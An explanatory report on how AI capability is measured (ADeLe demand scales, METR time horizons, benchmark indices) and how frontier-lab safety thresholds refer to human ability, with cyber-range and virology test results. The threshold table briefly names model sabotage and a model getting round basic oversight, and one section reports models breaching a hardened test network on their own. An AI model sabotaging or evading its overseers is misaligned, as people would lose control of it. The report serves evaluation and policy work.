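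Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for it. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings.

One of these is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, and level 4 for knowledge of natural sciences. It gave the question a 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality. It also gave a 2 on six scales, including quantitative reasoning and volume, a 1 on two scales, and a 0 on five, including everyday knowledge and modelling other minds. So the question mainly tests medical knowledge, and a model that reasons well but knows little medicine will probably fail it.

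### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand no more on any other scale. The medical question therefore counts only towards applied sciences, at level 5. They then plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a falling S-shaped curve, and take the level where it crosses 50% as the model's ability.

For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 questions qualified for the natural-science scale, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. If the curve has a slope of 1 (a value chosen here for illustration), the expected success rates are:

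| Demand level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 91% | 79% | 57% | 33% |

The model still fails about two in five questions at level 4, so an ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that it can do everything up to that level.

The model's average on these questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower the average to below 40% but would not change the success rate at each level or the ability score of 4.3. The ability score also depends only on that model's answers, so adding a hundred new models to the analysis would not change it, whereas a factor analysis would have to be redone.

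But under this rule for choosing questions, a failure can count against the wrong ability. A model might fail the medical question because it doesn't know enough natural science, yet the failure would lower its score for applied sciences and be left out of the natural-science curve. This matters most for models with jagged profiles, since their failures are the most likely to come from an ability other than the one a question demands most.

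In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from early 2025 or before. Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on logic, on numbers and, less predictably, on modelling other minds. That last result is based on only about 300 questions.

### Benchmarks that test something else

Benchmark developers usually state what their test measures. Zhou and colleagues checked these statements with two rules. They count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions demand at least level 2 of it on average, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They count it as specific if the average demand on every other scale is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both sensitivity and specificity.

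| Benchmark | What its developers say it measures | Scales it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem solving | Atypicality |
| SciBench | Scientific problem solving | Knowledge of applied and natural sciences |
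| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, identifying relevant information, attention |

The profiles help to explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, though both test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively, while a hard OlymMATH question requires about 4, sometimes 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning but more knowledge of the sciences.

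Someone who read only the GSM8K score would conclude that the model reasons well, and someone who read only the hard OlymMATH score would conclude the opposite.

However, the verdict on the benchmarks depends on strict cut-offs. A set of uniformly hard logic puzzles would fail the sensitivity rule because its levels vary too little, even if it separated the strongest models well. It is also hard to test one ability alone, since hardly anyone could write an olympiad problem that needs logic but no abstraction. It is safer to use the demand profiles to see what a benchmark contains than to sort benchmarks into valid and invalid.

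### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model, using only a question's demand levels and its guessability. They compared these predictors with two kinds based on the question's wording. One uses an average of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, and the other is a small Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose. Their supplement adds cruder ratings, such as GPT-4o's answer when asked how difficult a question is from 1 to 5.

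The measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative scales | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
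| Fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | Larger fall |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | Larger fall |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The demand levels rank questions better than the fine-tuned model when the tasks are new, but not when they are familiar. On familiar tasks, their predicted probabilities were still closer to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. Training with the demand levels took about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while training the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

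On familiar tasks, predictions based on 18 careful ratings score 11 points higher than those based on a single offhand rating (0.84 against 0.73). On new benchmarks, where evaluators most need predictions, the lead shrinks to 5 points. Most of what carries over to an unfamiliar benchmark is therefore probably general difficulty, which fits the evidence that a single dominant factor underlies models' scores. The separate scales still add some predictive power, though six of them do nearly as well as the full set.

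Zhou and colleagues report in their preprint that the loss on new benchmarks was also uneven, with AUROC falling by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the larger loss better indicates how the method would perform today. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that their questions cover. They could fix both with more data.

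These tests also bear on whether strengths can offset weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that needs no training. It converts the gap between ability and demand on each scale into a chance of success, then combines these chances with the generalized mean, a family of averages that Fourati applied to GPT-5's profile. Of the three exponents they report, 0.25 gave the highest AUROC, at 0.757, compared with 0.741 for an arithmetic mean (exponent 1) and 0.738 for a geometric mean (exponent 0). A serious shortfall on one scale therefore seems to lower the chance of success more than an arithmetic mean implies, but less than a geometric mean does. The differences are small, but the comparison at least tests an averaging rule against models' successes and failures.

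### What is still human in the scales

Zhou and colleagues call their scales "non-populational" because a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are tested, but that doesn't make the scales independent of people.

Zhou and colleagues developed their list of abilities from the 14 that Tolan and colleagues had used to link jobs to AI benchmarks, which drew on CHC theory and other human taxonomies, along with research on animals and AI. They departed from the human model by separating two abilities whenever they could imagine many tasks that need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two always rise and fall together in people or in models. This guards against missing an ability on which all of today's models are equal, which factor analysis cannot detect. However, it also replaces a statistical criterion with the judgment of researchers, who can only imagine tasks for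 abilities they already have words for.

GPT-4o rates the questions, and people checked only a sample of its ratings. Five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three rating each question, and settled the larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. On a six-level scale, two sets of ratings that always differed by exactly one level would score about 0.83, so even at 0.86, many of GPT-4o's ratings could be one level off from the human ratings.

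GPT-4o was one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict both when it rated the tasks itself and when DeepSeek-V3 rated them, as Zhou and colleagues report in the supplement. This suggests that self-rating doesn't explain the result. The overall accuracy of the predictions also hardly changed when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating.

The levels themselves raise a harder problem. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. To make the levels of the other abilities comparable, Zhou and colleagues adopted a rule of thumb that places a question at level l if about 10ˡ people are enough to include, with 95% certainty, at least one who answers correctly. A level 4 question should therefore be one that between 0.03% and 0.3% of people can answer, since a group of 10,000 is large enough at the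 lower rate and a group of 1,000 at the higher.

The paper breaks this rule in one of its examples by suggesting level 4 for the Sally–Anne test. In this test, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds answer correctly. Level 4 may reasonably describe how much reasoning about other people's minds the test involves, but it can't also mean that one person in a thousand passes. Until someone calibrates the levels against real people, a model rated 4 in both social cognition and natural sciences may be ordinary at one and exceptional at the other.

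Zhou and colleagues also intend the levels as a ratio scale, like length, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They explain this as a halving of the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure). On the curves they fit, however, the log-odds fall by a fixed amount per level. With an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, for example, the log-odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4. Such a curve gives a clear meaning to differences between abilities but not to "twice as able".

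### Scores above the hardest question

Version 1.0 of the question set covers only English text and leaves out hearing, images, robotics and work with tools. Zhou and colleagues say that others can add scales for these. No question has a rating above level 5, which is a more pressing limit for current models.

The ability scores can nevertheless exceed 5, because the fitted curve continues past the data. If a model gets 90% of level 1 questions and 70% of level 5 questions right, an S-curve through these two points crosses 50% at level 7.5. Getting just five percentage points more of the level 5 questions right would move the crossing to level 9. To steady the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success rate is zero at an imaginary level 20, and give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit. This makes the scores of strong models less erratic, but partly because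 the researchers chose where the curve ends.

This affects how much one can conclude from the growth in scores over time. Ability profiles now exist for 21 models, though not for Anthropic's Claude models. Among the models that led at their release, scores have risen roughly in a straight line on almost every group of scales, with no sign of a plateau, and the leaders have passed level 5 on all of them. The rise up to level 5 is well supported, but above that, the trend depends on how reliably models answer questions well within their ability, rather than on whether they can answer harder ones.

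The same method can place people on the scales. TIMSS, an international test of pupils' mathematics and science, publishes the share of pupils who answer each question correctly. One can use 183 of its questions for 13- and 14-year-olds to define a hypothetical good pupil who solves exactly the questions that at least 20% of real pupils solved. Leading models overtook this pupil in 2023 and 2024 on all seven groups of scales that allowed a comparison. These dates are approximate because real pupils sometimes miss easy questions. The comparison also covers only school-level questions, so it provides little evidence of how models compare with adult specialists.

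### Levels as shares of the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to supply the missing calibration. They include several of ADeLe's developers, and they define a question's level by the share p of the whole world's population that would answer it correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the logarithm. With base 10, each level divides the number of successful people by ten. In a world of about 8 billion people, this gives:

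| Level | Share who succeed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 8 billion |
| 1 | 10% | 800 million |
| 2 | 1% | 80 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 5 | 0.001% | 80,000 |

This is still a norm-referenced scale, but it spreads out the top, where percentiles bunch together. For example, the 99.9th and 99.999th percentiles, which look almost the same, become levels 3 and 5.

Base 10 was a working assumption, and the true base may differ between abilities. If one person in eight could answer the questions that the rubric puts at level 3, the base for that scale would be 2, because 2³ = 8. Level 5 would then mean that one person in 32 succeeds, rather than one in 100,000 as with base 10. A model that scored 5 on that scale would match what 250 million people can do, and its score on a common base-10 scale would be about 1.5.

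To estimate the bases, Romero and colleagues need success rates for the whole world, which nobody has measured. They start with text questions that large groups have already answered, taken from TIMSS, PISA (the OECD's test of 15-year-olds), the open reasoning test ICAR, the UK Biobank health study and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions made for language models. A language model rates each question's demands with the ADeLe rubrics. It then uses the question, the test-takers' success rate, and descriptions of the test-takers and the world's population to predict how many people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, language and health.

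Romero and colleagues tested this step on cases where they knew the answer. They had the model extrapolate from a subgroup, such as one age group or sex, to the full sample. They report that errors were low for the best prompts and that the order of difficulty was mostly preserved. After calibration, AI systems compared more favorably with people on knowledge than on other abilities.

The test is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the hard part of the task, which is predicting the results of people like a 60-year-old farmer who left school at 12, few of whom have ever taken these tests. Predicting the results of all pupils in a study from those of one group is much easier. PISA and TIMSS results are also public, so a language model may have partly memorized them. When other researchers used models to estimate how hard questions are for people, the models often underestimated the difficulty.

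Errors also grow at higher levels. If the model predicts that 10% of people can answer level 3 questions but the true figure is 5%, it is off by a factor of 2. These figures correspond to bases of 2.15 and 2.71, which imply that one person in 46 and one in 147 can answer level 5 questions, so the error grows to a factor of 3.2. Direct measurement can't easily correct this. If the true rate is one in 100,000, researchers would have to test about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

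Guessing also limits the difficulty level a multiple-choice question can reach. About a quarter of people who know nothing about the subject will pick the right answer from four options, so without a correction for luck, even a question on a very obscure subject could not rise much above level 0.6 on a base-10 scale.

Even a perfect calibration would be limited by the number of people alive. With base 10, a question that exactly one living person can answer has a level of about 9.9, and the formula gives infinity for a problem that nobody has solved. The rubrics could in principle describe higher levels in words, but those levels would not correspond to any share of the population.

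### One index from many benchmarks

Two other scales do not use a list of abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single index. It gives each model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number, and estimates both by fitting a version of the item response formula to published scores.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model, A, scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer model, B, scores 88%. With a slope of 1, B is 2 units more capable than A. If B scores 12% on a hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above B's capability. If the newest model, C, scores 73% on the hard benchmark, C's capability is 1 unit above that difficulty. C is then 5 units more capable than A, although no single benchmark could have measured both.

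The index needs no human data, and it has no ceiling as long as someone keeps writing harder benchmarks. That makes it useful for studying the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means developers can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the computing power it took a year earlier.

However, a gain of 2 units has no meaning outside the index. It does not correspond to any task that a model can now do, and all the scores can shift when new models or benchmarks are added. Like any single number, the index also hides uneven abilities, and a different mix of benchmarks could change which of two models ranks higher.

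### Hours of skilled work

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. Most of the tasks involve software. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. As with ADeLe, the estimate comes from an S-curve, but with the logarithm of time in place of a demand level.

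In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. Romero and colleagues cite an earlier METR estimate of seven months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

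Hours are easier to understand than levels or index points, and a manager can relate them to a job. But they measure how long a task takes, not how rare the ability to do it is. Copying out a long table may take 20 hours, though almost anyone can do it, and a mathematician may need ten minutes for a step that one person in a million would find. ADeLe separates the two by giving time its own scale, called volume. METR's horizon combines them and applies only to the kinds of work that METR has timed, so a model with a 27-hour horizon in software could still fail a five-minute task that requires good eyesight.

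METR's time horizon becomes harder to measure as models improve, because finding where a model fails half of the time requires tasks longer than its horizon. If the trend continues for another year, the horizon will be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take around 400 weeks of skilled work, and models would have improved before it was finished. Much of what a researcher does in seven weeks also has no answer key. METR found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well, and that they usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

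Evaluators can already use demand levels to predict which questions a model will fail, without ranking the model against anyone. Comparing the model with people still requires human data, and the scales differ mainly in how much of it they need and at what point it is no longer available.

| Scale | Human data needed | Ceiling | Shows a profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human percentile | Results from a sample of people on the same test | The best person in the sample | Yes, with a separate test for each ability |
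| ADeLe | None to score a model, but the rubrics rely on human concepts and rough guesses about how many people succeed | None in principle, but no questions above level 5 | Yes, on 18 scales |
| World-population levels of Romero and colleagues | Success rates on each question and a description of who took it | About level 9.9 with base 10 | Yes, on the same scales |
| Joined index of Ho and colleagues | None | None while harder benchmarks keep appearing | No |
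| METR's time horizon | Working times of skilled people on each task | The longest tasks that people have time to complete | No |

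## How do capability thresholds refer to human ability today?

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model has become dangerous. They define most of these thresholds by a kind of person the model could help or replace, or by something harmful it could do. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. Companies rarely use a percentile or an ability scale for this purpose.

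METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies. The three most important policies for the leading American models are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties.

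The wording of thresholds changes often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its framework, though OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds in September.

### The thresholds and their kinds

The table sorts the thresholds into four kinds. "Help" means the model adds to what certain people can do. "Human equivalent" means the model can do the work of an expert or a type of employee. "Feat" means the model can do a specified thing, regardless of who else can do it. "Rate" means a speed of AI progress.

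| Source | Threshold | What the model must do | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Help a novice create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed | Help |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a biological threat without people | Help, feat |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Feat |
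| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Feat |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Have the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Human equivalent |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, Critical | Outdo human research scientists, or produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Human equivalent, rate |
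| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them | Help |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Substitute for scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Human equivalent |
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Feat |
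| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress | Human equivalent, rate |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Help |
| Google DeepMind | The same, at a lower "tracked" level | Help the same people enough to risk significant but not severe harm | Help |
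| Google DeepMind | Cyberattack | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | Help |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Feat |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness ("tracked") | Get round basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Feat |
| Google DeepMind | Research acceleration | Have sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Rate |
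| Google DeepMind | Research automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Human equivalent |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks | Reach levels that each developer defines for itself | Developer's choice |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Have used more than 10²⁵ operations in training | Training compute |

None of the 17 company thresholds contains a percentile or a test score, and ten mention a kind of person or employee. The Code of Practice lists four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It requires developers to set the levels themselves, define them in terms of capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

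These policies make little use of broad mental abilities. Google DeepMind's framework expects risk assessments to cover reasoning, scientific understanding and tool use, but sets no level for any of them. A month before the framework was published, the company's researchers had proposed measuring ten faculties in AI systems as percentiles of human performance. The company evidently treats describing progress towards AGI and deciding when to add safeguards as separate tasks.

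### Novices, specialists and whole research teams

A threshold for how much a model helps people is a claim about what those people can do with it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test of such a threshold in which novices carry out a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and their success rates are compared. A model with a very jagged ability profile can still be dangerous, even if it is no better than anyone at the whole task, because the novice supplies the hands, eyes and long-term memory that it lacks.

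Such trials need many people. Suppose that 6 of 40 novices succeed without the model (15%) and 14 of 40 succeed with it (35%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) = 0.094

so the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points on a gain of 20. Even when the success rate more than doubles, the result barely stands out from chance. The companies also don't define how large a gain has to be before the help is "significant" or "meaningful".

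All three companies judge today's model against a baseline with weaker AI or none. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021 for novices and the researchers of 2024 for self-improvement. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023 for its novel-weapons threshold, and Google DeepMind a world without generative AI. This protects the thresholds from ageing norms. If the baseline were a novice who already had last year's chatbot, each new model might add too little to reach the threshold, however much the models added in total.

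Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to a norm. A model meets it if it can stand in for one of a "small number" of world-leading specialists, and a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example. On the base-10 scale of Romero and colleagues, a tenth as many people succeed at each level as at the one below, so a task that only a few hundred of 8 billion people can do falls between levels 7 and 8. Evaluators could not locate that level by testing a sample of people, so they have to argue from what the specialists contribute to a project.

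The employee thresholds are strict in a different way, because a system that could do everything Anthropic's researchers do except one essential task could not replace all of them. Anthropic also requires the replacement to be cost-competitive, which it defines as within a factor of five.

A system with uneven abilities could still transform research long before it met that standard, which is a good reason for the alternative criterion, a doubled rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Progress has doubled when one year brings the gain of two such years, which is 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic would compare the new rate with the fastest it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused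 much of the change.

### What counts as evidence

OpenAI starts with automated tests that serve as proxies for a threshold, then follows them with more detailed studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months with its test results, other evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions.

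Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give warning before a model reaches them. These thresholds can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. For research automation, the company may also use records of how much AI has sped up its own work, since it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder to automate research than it does. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, approves of most of the changes in the framework's latest version but finds that it still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability.

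The EU's Code of Practice gives examples of acceptable evaluation methods, including question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break safeguards and trials of how much a model helps people. Comparison with people is one of several permitted forms of evidence, so a developer can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold without testing any people. Signatories also have to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report to the AI Office.

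### Virologists tested in their own fields

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the more careful comparisons between models and specialists. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced it in April 2025 with 322 questions, collected from virologists, about problems that arise in laboratory work. The questions draw on practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks, and many include images. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being correct.

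For the human baseline, 36 virologists each answered questions chosen to match their own specialities. They could search the internet but not consult a chatbot. On average they got 22.1% of their questions right, while OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, got 43.8% right. Götting and colleagues also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 did better than 34 of the 36 (94%).

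This design compares o3 with working experts in their own areas of expertise. It avoids the main fault in OpenAI's original percentile for GPT-4's bar exam result, which compared the model with a group of mostly people who had already failed the exam. But because there were only 36 experts, the 95% range for o3's percentile runs from about the 82nd to the 98th.

The strict marking may also exaggerate the gap. If errors are independent, a test-taker who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵). At 85% per statement, that rises to 44% (0.85⁵). A model could therefore score twice as high as the virologists while being only 11 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

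xAI reported a score of about 60% for Grok 4 in August 2025, and newer models have probably passed that. The percentile can hardly record the improvement, since only two of the virologists were still ahead of o3.

None of the companies' biological thresholds mentions this test or a rank among virologists, so the result bears on them only indirectly. A model that solves laboratory problems better than most specialists could probably help a novice whose experiment has failed, but the novice also has to notice the problem, describe it and carry out the advice by hand. Only a trial with novices measures whether they can do this.

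### A company network with no planted way in

Cybersecurity thresholds are easier to test by having a model perform the feat itself, because an evaluator can build a target and let the model attack it. OpenAI's models moved through these thresholds quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the model as the company's first general-purpose one with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI says that Astra, if given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and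 work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

In December, outside evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that evaluators build for attack exercises. Many contain flaws planted for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has no planted flaws. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range imitates a company network whose design had been through a security review, so a successful attacker has to find a route the designers didn't know about.

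GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, for the first time, a model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

The institute concluded, without a human sample, that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. A model that breaks into Zero Energy unaided can attack a hardened target, regardless of what share of security professionals could do the same. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which is arguably more informative than a percentile because it indicates how many attackers could afford to try.

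A feat is also limited as evidence. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (0.78¹² = 0.05), and all the runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would succeed elsewhere. The network had no defenders responding to the attack, a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions. The result therefore fits the half of OpenAI's definition about a complete attack on a hardened target better than the half about flaws in many real systems.

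### Training compute as a trigger

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The reference population is the leading models of the day, so the standard rises as they improve. Because this is hard to apply directly, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below this threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later training such as reinforcement learning.

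Training compute has practical advantages over any test of ability. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and it involves no test questions that could leak. An outside body can also check it, at least roughly, by monitoring large computing clusters.

However, the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ about 15 months later (log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years). A model as capable as those a fixed limit was written for could then fall below that limit.

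On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better methods have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the very strongest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it remains useful for predicting who can advance quickly, even if it is a poor measure of what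 a particular model can do.

### Pretraining loss as a measure for pacing

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a different measure in November. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of

−log(probability given to the token that came next)

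over text that it has not seen before. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of options. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the proposal, explaining that pacing is meant to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve and the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as an application of Ho and colleagues' method for joining many benchmarks into one scale.

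Loss captures improvements in pretraining methods that a count of operations would miss. But Kaplan does not consider it a sufficient basis for a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI data in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, or to spend the waiting time developing better training methods.

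Developers could also evade the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think that a limit on perplexity would be better than none and could be one part of a good system.

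One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of progress, and whether the pace appears to have doubled also depends on the measure. The doubling time of METR's time horizons has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, so the horizons are now doubling nearly twice as fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Neither figure shows how much of the acceleration came from automated research.

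Human performance plays no part in calculating either loss or the index. Adding a human mark to the loss scale would not help much, because people are poor at predicting the next token. In a 2022 experiment by Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, language models were superhuman before anyone wrote a safety policy for them. In Pachocki's proposal, the human ability that matters is how well the developers can monitor the model, which they have to show.

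According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a company post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also calls for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would change as confidence in safety improves and as people become more capable, but OpenAI has not yet said what they should be. To set them, developers would need a scale that measures human ability and extends well above the best human performance, which neither percentiles nor loss can provide.

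## What goes wrong when a policy threshold rests on a human-based score?

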